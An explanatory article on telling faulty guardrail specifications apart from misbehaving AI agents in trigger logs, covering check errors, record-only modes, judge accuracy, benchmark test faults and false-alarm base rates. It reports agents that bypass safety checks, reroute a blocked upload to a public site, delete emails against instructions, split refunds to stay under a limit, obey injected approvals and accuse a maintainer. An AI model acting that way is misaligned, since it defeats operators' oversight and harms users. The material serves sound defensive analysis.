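# Telling a faulty specification apart from a misbehaving agent in guardrail trigger logs

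## What a guardrail trigger can mean

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like send mail, edit files or pay out money. It reads a request, chooses a tool and its inputs, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. A guardrail is an automatic check on what the agent receives, does or produces. It can block an action, send it to a person for approval, or only record it. A trigger is a logged event in which a guardrail fired. A trigger alone doesn't show whether the agent did something its operator did not want, or whether the check or the rule behind it is faulty.

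Operators place these checks outside the agent because they cannot rely on it to follow written limits on its own. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the manual for a service that runs agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that agents may misread business rules or exceed their authority. In tests without guardrails, agents did break rules, at widely varying rates. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), five models acted as agents in a simulated customer service benchmark, and a judging model flagged 9.7% of the episodes for breaking the benchmark's policy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that between 20% and 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks, broke requirements that ordinary code could have enforced. A trigger may well result from the agent's behavior, but it can also result from a mistake by the people who wrote the rule or built the check.

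### Kinds of check

The simplest check is a fixed rule in code, which always gives the same result for the same call. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a refund tool runs only when the amount is below $1,000, and the service blocks any call that no rule explicitly permits.

A trained classifier scores a text for some category, and the operator sets the threshold at which the guardrail fires. The example in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* forbids messages that score above 0.7 for violent content. A trigger from this kind of check means that a score crossed the operator's threshold, and the AWS manual warns that a threshold set too low blocks legitimate requests.

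Some checks are themselves language models, which read the action and judge it against written criteria. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support agent with a second model that checks only whether the user wants help with maths homework. Anthropic uses a more elaborate judge for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. On 10,000 real tool calls, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

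In the last kind of check, the run pauses while a person reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it. Reviewers are often inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic judge stopped 89%. An approval in the log is therefore poor evidence that the action was harmless.

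### What a log entry contains

Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, set a refund limit of 1,000 dollars and requested a refund of 2,000. With the limit enforced, the log entry contained a time, some identifying numbers, an error flag and a message that policy enforcement did not allow the call because there were "no determining policies". The service refuses any call that no rule permits, so there is no matching rule to name when a refund is too large. The entry included neither the limit nor the amount requested. When Kanno set the guardrail to record decisions without enforcing them, the refund went through, and its entries in the ordinary log looked just like those for a permitted refund. The refusal appeared only in a separate tracing record.

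Other products log more. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, the guide to another agent platform, describes an audit log that names the guardrail and marks the result as blocked or masked. But none of these entries record what the operator wanted. To find that out, an investigator needs the trace (the full record of the run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and results) and usually has to ask the operator as well.

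### From intent to action

A guardrail works only when four things agree: the operator's intent, the written rule, the check and the agent's action. The intent is what the operator wants, whether or not they wrote it down, and the rule states part of it. Somebody turns the rule into a check, which compares the agent's action with the rule as implemented. The operator's instructions, rules and checks together make up the specification.

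A rule can easily fail to match its writer's intent, because a short rule covers cases the writer never pictured. Anthropic's judge has more than twenty default blocking rules, along with a list of exceptions for cases where a rule "technically matches but the action is benign", such as installing software that the project already lists as required. Such faults can also arise between documents. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked 216 runs of published add-on packages for agents against the packages' own written rules and confirmed that 34 runs broke them. Among those 34, it found a defect in how NVIDIA's specifications fitted together, which the maintainer acknowledged.

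Errors in translating a rule into a check are smaller and harder to see. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains one, apparently by accident. Its example rule limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would obey the rule and still trigger the check. Classifiers and pattern-matchers make a different kind of error. Redpanda's guide notes that ordinary computer code can contain strings that resemble personal data.

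The remaining link is the agent's own conduct, which is where most people look first.

### Four verdicts on one refund rule

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop's rule says that refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor's approval, and it is intended to make sure a person looks at large payments before the money leaves. To enforce the rule, a programmer has built a check into the refund tool. The check allows a call if the amount is less than 200 dollars or if a supervisor's approval is attached. Otherwise, it blocks the call and logs it. One week, the log contains four triggers that differ only in the amount.

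The 200-dollar trigger concerns a returned jacket that cost exactly 200 dollars. The rule covers only refunds above 200 dollars, so the agent did not break it. The check fired because the programmer wrote "less than 200" where the rule required "200 or less". This is a check error, which means that a check fired although the written rule was not broken.

The 340-dollar trigger concerns a heater that the shop has recalled as a fire risk. The shop has promised every buyer their money back the same day, and the agent's instructions tell it to pay at once. Nobody thought to amend the approval rule. Here the agent did break the rule as written, by doing what the shop wants, and the verdict is a faulty rule. (Security teams have a neighbouring term, the benign trigger, for an alarm that matched its rule correctly but has a legitimate explanation.)

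The 215-dollar payment that set off the guardrail was 185 dollars for a lamp and 30 for return postage. Two supervisors who both know the business read the rule differently: one counts postage as part of the refund, and the other counts only the price of the goods. A rule is ambiguous when competent readers disagree like this about whether it was broken, and examining the agent further will not settle the disagreement.

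The shop built its guardrail to catch cases like the 480-dollar trigger. A customer reports that a camera never arrived, the courier has a signature for it, and the agent tries to pay without consulting anyone. This is unwanted behaviour because the agent acted against the operator's intent. Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a similar real case to Digital Today, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

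A single trigger can involve both a faulty specification and a misbehaving agent. Suppose the customer never returned the jacket, and the agent tried to refund the 200 dollars without checking. The guardrail still misfired, because the approval rule doesn't cover a refund of that size, but the agent also tried to give away money the shop wanted to keep. An agent can also misbehave when a request is ambiguous. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent started deleting the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the deletion was irreversible, and the agent could have asked first.

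### Three kinds of unwanted behaviour

The 480-dollar trigger needs a further split, because the same log line can come from three quite different runs.

In one of them, the agent looked up the order, found a supervisor's approval for a different order, and mistook it for the right one. Agents make many honest mistakes like this when they lack the facts a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents risky tasks but withheld the details they needed to apply company policy, and they broke the policy in 286 of 300 runs. Adding the general rules to the instructions, still without the details, reduced that to 122. The fix is to put the missing fact where the agent will see it. *LEANGUARD* counted 551 simpler mistakes, all malformed or impossible tool calls, and nearly all made by telecom agents trying to use tools that belonged to the customer's device.

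In another run, the customer attached a letter with a line addressed to the shop's software, which stated that a supervisor had already approved the payment, and the agent accepted this as true. This is prompt injection, or manipulation by outside text. The shop is dealing with an attacker, so it needs to screen what the agent reads and stop treating customers' attachments as a source of approvals. Training the agent on the refund limit would not address the injection, and the agent may already have been able to apply the limit correctly.

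In the third run, the agent notes in its reasoning that the refund needs approval, that the supervisor is slow to answer, and that the customer is upset, then pays the refund anyway. Because the agent disregarded what it knew, the fault may lie in the model itself, and the operator may have to retrain it, reduce its powers or withdraw it. In a similar case from Anthropic, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated work goes wrong, counted 88 cases of agents bypassing or disabling controls, compared with 498 in which they went beyond the task and 276 in which they took a consequential step without asking.

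Anthropic draws these lines a little differently, separating overeager agents, which try to help the user but go further than the user would approve, from misaligned models, which pursue a goal of their own. Either can amount to disregard. But an overeager agent that acted without the limit in its context made an honest mistake, and it can be hard to establish whether the limit was there. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had behaved for weeks on a test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the instruction appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it tried to fit in all the mail. Yet when Yue asked afterwards, the agent answered that it remembered the instruction and had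 violated it. If the instruction really was gone, the agent made an honest mistake and its confession was false. An agent's later account of its own motives to an angry user is weak evidence of disregard.

### The cell that leaves no trigger

Whether an action broke a rule and whether it broke the operator's intent are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Intent kept | Intent broken |
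|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Faulty rule | Unwanted behaviour that a rule forbids |
| Rule not broken | Ordinary work; a trigger here is a check error | Unwanted behaviour that no rule forbids; no trigger |

An ambiguous rule belongs on the line between the two rows, since readers cannot agree which side the action falls on.

Cases in the lower right cell never appear in the log unless a faulty check fires on them, as with the jacket that never came back. Suppose the shop's agent pays out the 480 dollars for the camera as three refunds of 160. Each is under the limit, so the check doesn't fire. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. Much of the conduct in this cell doesn't involve exploiting rules. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a software project that rejected a coding agent's contribution because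 an AI had written it. The agent looked up the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The taxonomy classifies this as overreach, separately from cases in which agents ignored rules set in advance. Such conduct has to be discovered by means other than the guardrail log. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed in July 2026 that unusual amounts of data were leaving its research systems during a test, and found that in 10 of 122 runs agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

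The log also omits some cases from the top row of the table, because checks miss things. There can be many problems even when the log shows few or no triggers.

That matters when the operator acts on a verdict, because the wrong repair can also reduce the number of triggers. Suppose the shop reads all four triggers as false alarms and raises the limit to 500 dollars. The recall refunds go out on time, but so does the next 480-dollar payment for a camera that did arrive, and no trigger records it. For a guardrail that blocks legitimate traffic, Redpanda's guide suggests lowering its strength or narrowing what it matches, which is sound advice once somebody has established that the traffic is legitimate. If the shop instead blames the agent and retrains it to wait for approval every time, the triggers stop, but people with a dangerous heater have to wait for a supervisor to approve their refunds.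 If the shop replaces the agent, the new one will receive the same instructions and run into the same rule at the next recall.

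## Checking the log and the check before judging the agent

A faulty check can fire on good conduct, so an investigator should test the check before judging the agent. Testing it requires a log that shows what input the check received and how it produced its result.

### What an entry needs to contain

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Text and version of the rule, and of the code that applies it | Did the action break the rule in force at that moment? |
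| Exact input to the check | Did the check have the facts it needed? |
| Score and threshold, if there are any | Was the case clear or borderline? |
| Version and instructions of the agent's model and of any model that acted as judge | Can somebody repeat the decision? |
| Trace before and after the trigger | What did the agent know, and where did its information come from? |
| Whether the guardrail blocked the action or only recorded it | Did the action take effect? |
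| What the agent did next | Did it stop, ask, retry or try another route? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why investigators need records like these. It adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. For an AI agent, the causes may lie in the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding code) or in the context (the task, the tools and the available information). The agent may also have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan wrongly.

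The user's request and the files or web pages the agent read can reveal a problem in the context. Logs from the surrounding code, including guardrail outputs, and a list of recent changes can reveal a fault in the system. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the main model. Their framework is a proposal, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

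Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. From the public record, they could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own, which would be manipulation by outside text, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be closer to disregard. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that passed between components, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes does not always match the process that produced its action.

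The check's exact input matters because the full trace often contains information the check did not receive. Anthropic's judge, for instance, does not receive tool outputs. If the agent looks up a job number and then tries to cancel that job, the judge's input does not show whether the agent found the number or invented it. A block may therefore be reasonable given that input and still look absurd to an investigator who has read the whole trace.

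The check's version matters because checks change. By August 2026, Anthropic had given its judge more information, including whether a code upload's destination is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work, so the same command could get different verdicts in March and August. In the refund example, if the programmer corrects "less than 200" on Wednesday, the current code will no longer reproduce Monday's jacket trigger.

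These records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues also ask for details that an ordinary activity log may omit, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

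Some log entries look like blocks even though the guardrail never reached a judgement. Redpanda's platform, for example, rejects a request with an error if it cannot complete the guardrail evaluation, which may happen only because credentials have expired. When a guardrail does block a request, a person in a chat window receives the refusal as an ordinary reply, but an agent usually receives an error code. The log should keep the message the agent received, because retrying is normal after a technical fault but more suspicious after a clear refusal.

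Trying another route after a block is also ambiguous, so the investigator has to judge the new route by its effects. Anthropic's judge sends the agent its reason for the block, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Cursor, which makes a coding agent with a similar check, reports that agents often respond to a block by narrowing the action, choosing a different tool or avoiding the step. But in one of Anthropic's cases, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

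### What blocking hides

Once a guardrail blocks an action, the agent's later actions are reactions to the block, so the log can't show whether the agent would otherwise have made one bad payment or fifty, or whether it would have noticed its mistake and reversed it.

System administrators met this problem long before AI agents. SELinux, a security system for Linux, can either block forbidden access or only log it. Walsh (2004), in *AVC denied messages from booting?*, answered a user puzzled by the number of denials in a log. If SELinux is blocking access, a program that tries to read every file in a directory stops at the first denial, but if SELinux is only logging, the program continues and the log contains a denial for each file. An investigator therefore can't compare denial counts from the two modes.

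Record-only mode can be limited to part of a system. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*, a manual for its version of Linux, describes how to apply it to a single process while the rest of the machine stays protected. AWS lets users apply it to individual agent rules. Its service reports how often a record-only rule fired and how often it would have changed the outcome. The second number can be smaller because another rule may already have blocked the request. For classifiers, the service also records the score and the threshold. AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of real traffic and having people label samples from the high, middle and low parts of the score range.

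In the AWS service, an operator can set a single rule or the entire set of rules to record-only. If the entire set is record-only, a rule marked "active" blocks nothing. This could easily mislead an investigator, so the log has to show both settings.

Record-only mode lets the harmful action go through. With the refund agent, the shop would lose the money. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of published add-on packages by replacing outside command-line tools with stand-ins that only logged each call. But an agent working with stand-ins doesn't receive real results, so its later steps may differ from those of a live run.

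### Microsoft's order of work

Microsoft publishes a triage procedure for teams whose agents fail tests. Its order of steps is also useful for guardrail triggers, although tests, unlike triggers, have expected answers written in advance.

The team first confirms that data sources, outside services and login tokens worked during the run, and that the test used the intended configuration. If something was broken, the team fixes it and repeats the run before going further. In the refund example, a supervisor's approval might exist in a database that the refund tool could not reach.

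The team then examines the failures, starting with safety and compliance. If there are more than about 15, Microsoft advises reading a few from the lowest-scoring set of tests, since the failures may share a cause.

Next comes the evaluation itself. For each failure, a person reads the agent's actual response and answers these questions in order:

1. Would a real user be satisfied with the response, even though it failed?
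2. Is the expected answer current and accurate?
3. Does the test resemble something a real user would ask?
4. Could another reasonable response also be correct, although the grader rejects it?
5. Does the grading method suit the quality under test?

A yes to the first or fourth question, or a no to any of the others, points to a fault in the evaluation. In one of Microsoft's examples, a shop has shortened its return period to 15 days but the test still uses 30. In another, a grader that requires the words "cold water" fails an answer that recommends "cool water, 30 degrees C". For a guardrail trigger, the first question becomes whether the operator would accept the action. If so, the check or the rule is at fault, and the investigator has to compare the action with the written rule to find out which.

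Microsoft also has teams test the grader on five to ten cases whose correct result they know from manual review. If the grader disagrees with the manual result on more than 20% of them, the team recalibrates it before examining the agent. This quick screen is too small to show that a grader is reliable. A grader that gets 30% of all cases wrong would still pass a ten-case test about 38% of the time and a five-case test about 53% of the time.

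The team examines the agent only after checking the log and the check itself. It looks at which source the agent consulted, which tool it called and what inputs it supplied. If the agent made the right call and the tool failed, Microsoft advises repairing the tool. If a failure persists after several changes to the instructions and configuration, the team considers whether the platform or the model is unable to do the task.

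At this stage, the procedure traces most agent failures to the agent's configuration. If an agent strays out of scope, the team defines its scope more clearly, and if it obeys an injected instruction, the team adds safety guidance. The procedure has no branch for an agent that understood a clear instruction and disregarded it. It does allow for several causes at once, in which case the team fixes the evaluation first and reruns the test before changing the agent. This matters in cases like the unreturned jacket, where finding an error in the check doesn't prove the agent behaved correctly.

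### How a correct rule becomes a wrong check

Language models now help turn written rules into checks. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write a rule in plain words and the service converts it into Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. AWS also automatically analyzes the rules, rejects some faulty ones, and describes the problem to the author. However, a translated rule can have no formal errors and still mean something different from the original.

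VIGIL, which Li and colleagues built to enforce the written rules of add-on packages, shows how this happens. Ordinary code first converts the agent's run into a list of events, each with an action, its inputs, whether it succeeded and part of its output. A language model then translates the written rules into a small formal language, using only terms that occur in that list. Finally, a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the events with the rules. If they conflict, VIGIL identifies the call at fault and can block it if it is still pending.

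Many of the rules concern the order of events. For example, an agent may have to validate a file before handing it over. If A(e) means that event e is a handover and B(e) means that it is a validation, the rule is that for every event e, if A(e), then B(e′) for some earlier event e′. A further condition can require both events to concern the same file, so that validating one file doesn't satisfy the rule for another.

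In one test case, a written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule, so VIGIL fired when the agent rescheduled a single event. The solver had applied the formal rule correctly, and the agent had done nothing that the written rule forbade. VIGIL validates each translation by confirming that its terms correspond to things that occurred in the run, which can catch an invented term but not a missing qualifier. A person has to compare the formal rule with the original wording and check whether each limiting word still has an effect.

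### Comparing checks on the same runs

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a written rule and 80 did not. They applied three other checks to the same runs and rules. Two of these, AgentSpec and Progent, check each action as the agent proposes it, and Progent uses a list of permitted calls. The third, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole trace and gave a verdict.

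| Check | Rule-breaking runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Given the same agent behavior and the same rules, AgentSpec flagged 46 runs and Progent flagged 87. All of Progent's false alarms came from harmless calls that were missing from its list of allowed calls. The comparison puts both systems at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues built this set specifically to test rules that depend on earlier events, which the two systems could only approximate.

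When the language-model judge flagged a run, it was right in 48 of 53 cases, about the same rate as VIGIL's 69 of 77, but it missed a third of the violations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the two caught nearly the same number of violations, 297 and 298. On SafeAgentBench, which tests household robots and similar agents in simulation, the judge flagged 41 harmless runs and VIGIL flagged four. An operator who has measured a judge's accuracy on one kind of rule knows little about its accuracy on another.

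The results also show a weakness in Microsoft's 20% threshold. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 29 of the 152 runs, or 19%, so it would have narrowly passed. A single disagreement rate combines misses and false alarms, which an investigator should count separately. Real logs probably contain harder cases than this set, since Li and colleagues discarded runs where the rules were ambiguous or the trace lacked the necessary evidence.

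Li and colleagues then removed the commands' inputs from VIGIL's record, leaving little more than the names of the actions. The share of violations it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. Even the full record left out some actions. One agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the rules required in between. VIGIL missed the violation because the log contained only the command that started the script.

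In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its language-model judge had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The judge did worse on cases of overreach when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs to its input. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

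Microsoft describes two other faults. A grading model may fail an answer for a made-up reason, for example that it omits the return policy when the policy is there. Anyone who rereads the answer can catch this. The model may also apply an uneven standard, such as passing short answers and failing longer ones of the same quality, which people can detect only by comparing several verdicts. Microsoft also lists different verdicts on the same case in different runs as a warning sign.

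A correct alert does not show who was at fault. In their study of published packages, Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. In one confirmed case, an example in Cloudflare's package broke the package's own rule about handling secrets, so an agent could break the rule by following the example. In another case, Databricks' package told agents to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after its version check did not return the required result. Li and colleagues attributed this to the agent, but the package's instructions for individual tasks never mentioned the version requirement, so the documents may have contributed.

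### A widely used check that rejected correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to fix it, and its solution is graded with hidden tests. AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on the benchmark. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to try to make the tests fair.

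OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

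In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description did not. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so many working solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that was not in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three together. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

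OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It corresponds to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A guardrail log is also a selected sample because it contains only cases in which a check fired, so false alarms will be more common among triggers than among the agent's actions as a whole.

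Some models passed tests that a correct solution to the problem as described would be expected to fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it had seen the parameter in training, in the software's later release notes, which partly explains its success.

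OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete work. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR examined this kind of error in SWE-bench Verified by asking four maintainers of the original projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

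The reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro each read the problem, the tests and the reference solution and reached a judgement before looking at the automated analysis. The same order suits guardrail triggers, where a reviewer would compare the action with the written rule before reading the guardrail's explanation of why it fired.

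## How many false alarms to expect from a sound check

The coding benchmarks rejected correct work because their tests were badly built. A well-built check also produces false alarms, meaning triggers with no unwanted behaviour behind them. If unwanted behaviour is rare, nearly all of the check's triggers can be false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Axelsson (1999) used a medical test to explain the problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The test is right for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease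 is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

The same calculation works for a guardrail. Let b be the base rate, the share of actions that are unwanted. Let d be the detection rate, the share of unwanted actions that set off the check, and f the false-positive rate, the share of all other actions that set it off. Out of N actions, the check fires on b·d·N unwanted ones and (1 − b)·f·N others. Precision, the share of triggers that are unwanted behaviour, is then

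precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to triggers. When b is small, precision reaches 50% only if f is about as small as b·d.

Axelsson's example is a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, each affecting about 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and flags one in 100,000 harmless events, where an event is a group of ten records. About two-thirds of its alarms are then real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. The false-positive rate matters much more. If the detector flags one in 1,000 harmless events, the security officer receives 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of the alarms are real.

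These were assumptions about a plausible network, not measurements. In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared the target false-positive rate of one in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors, several of which had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

Now suppose a large retailer runs the refund agent, which takes 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them unwanted. The check flags 90% of the unwanted actions and 0.5% of the other actions.

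| | Unwanted actions | Other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fires | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Check does not fire | 1 | 99,490 | 99,491 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The check correctly classifies 99.5% of harmless actions and 90% of unwanted ones, but only 9 of the 509 actions it flags are unwanted, a precision of about 1.8%. Catching every unwanted action would raise precision only to 2.0%. To reach 50% at the current detection rate, the check could flag no more than nine of the 99,990 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, which is less than a fiftieth of the present rate.

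Low precision also makes spot checks misleading. If a reviewer picks 50 of that day's 509 triggers at random, there is about a 40% chance that the sample will include none of the nine real ones, and the reviewer could easily conclude that the guardrail catches nothing.

The bottom row, which covers actions that did not trigger the check, is less reassuring than it looks. Only one in 99,491 of these actions was unwanted, but the rate would be only one in 10,000 with no check at all. Finding out how many unwanted actions a check misses takes a separate search.

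### What security teams found

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and investigates alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise alarms when nothing has happened, and two disagreed. One lead analyst said in an interview that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

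When the interviewers asked what counts as a false positive, they learned that many alarms had correctly detected what they were designed to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason to allow it. One tool, for instance, raised an alarm whenever it found an outdated and vulnerable version of Java. The alarms were correct, but many companies keep old versions because older systems depend on them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers like these, so that figure does not measure how often the tools were wrong.

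The 99% was one analyst's impression. One survey respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers instead of sampling at random.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that a network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks made up at least 27%. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks.

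The precision of this monitor therefore depends on what counts as a hit. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed ones count too. The same problem arises in guardrail logs when, for example, an agent tries to pay a refund to an account that no longer exists. The payment cannot go through, but the attempt may still be unwanted behaviour, and two teams that classify it differently will report different precision for the same check.

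Rare or abnormal patterns of alerts helped separate the successful attacks from the rest. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. This set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts. A single password alert would have been easy to miss among tens of thousands, but a database server that suddenly attacks outside machines stands out. Because one break-in can set off so many alerts, an investigator should group triggers by cause before counting them.

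The alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks during the period. Yang and colleagues warn that the percentages may not hold elsewhere, because their data come from a single site whose network is unusually open to outside researchers.

### When a false alarm is worth having

A benign trigger is evidence of a faulty rule only if the operator would have preferred the action to go ahead unchecked. Suppose the shop holds for review any refund to a card other than the one that paid for the goods. Most of these customers have replaced an expired card, and the shop wants them to get their money. But it wants someone to check first, because thieves also ask for refunds to a different card. The rule is working as intended even if 98% of its triggers are benign. With the recalled heater, however, the shop wanted the refund paid at once, and the approval rule prevented that.

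A broad rule is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of handling its alarms. If a reviewer's time costs 3 dollars per trigger, reviewing the retailer's 509 daily triggers costs 1,527 dollars and stops nine unwanted actions. The reviews save money if those actions would have cost the retailer more than about 170 dollars each on average. Small refunds might not reach that threshold, but for an agent that can delete a customer database, the reviews could be well worth their cost even at a precision of 1.8%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same trade-off in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, but a detector is useless if people ignore its alarms.

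Even a crude check can be worth keeping. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a tool that searches for "drop table", a database command that deletes data and is a common sign of an attack. One of the analyst's customers sells a piece of furniture apparently called that, and every sale sets off the alarm. These alarms are check errors, because the sales are not attacks. The analyst called the pattern poor but said the team could not turn it off. A narrower pattern might remove the false alarms without losing the real ones, but somebody would have to write and test it.

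The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's judge wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the mistake adds one retry. If each block ended the session, the same false-positive rate would make long tasks impractical. A customer whose refund is waiting for review can't try another route, so the shop needs either faster reviewers or a lower false-positive rate than a coding tool does.

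### What many alarms do to reviewers

The cost calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises the nine real triggers, but long runs of false alarms make this less likely. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on research into power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, compared with 98% at the retailer.

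In 2013, attackers put software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had recently installed raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the alarm, though that is an interpretation of one case.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic judge's rate did not change with session length. Tiredness may explain part of the testers' decline, since the experiment did not separate it from the effect of seeing many harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for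 approval, so they can be critical when a question seems worth their attention.

People may also switch off a check that interrupts them too often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A guardrail with many false alarms can therefore end up protecting very little, and its log will contain fewer triggers only because people have bypassed it.

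Other reviewers have an incentive to pass on doubtful alarms. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they do this to be safe, partly because a missed attack could bring a fine. Reviewers' labels are therefore poor evidence of precision, since they can make it look too low or too high. If a tired reviewer dismisses all 509 of the retailer's triggers, the precision calculated from those labels will be zero. To estimate the true figure, someone has to reread a sample of the triggers with enough time for each case.

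### Measured error rates of agent guardrails

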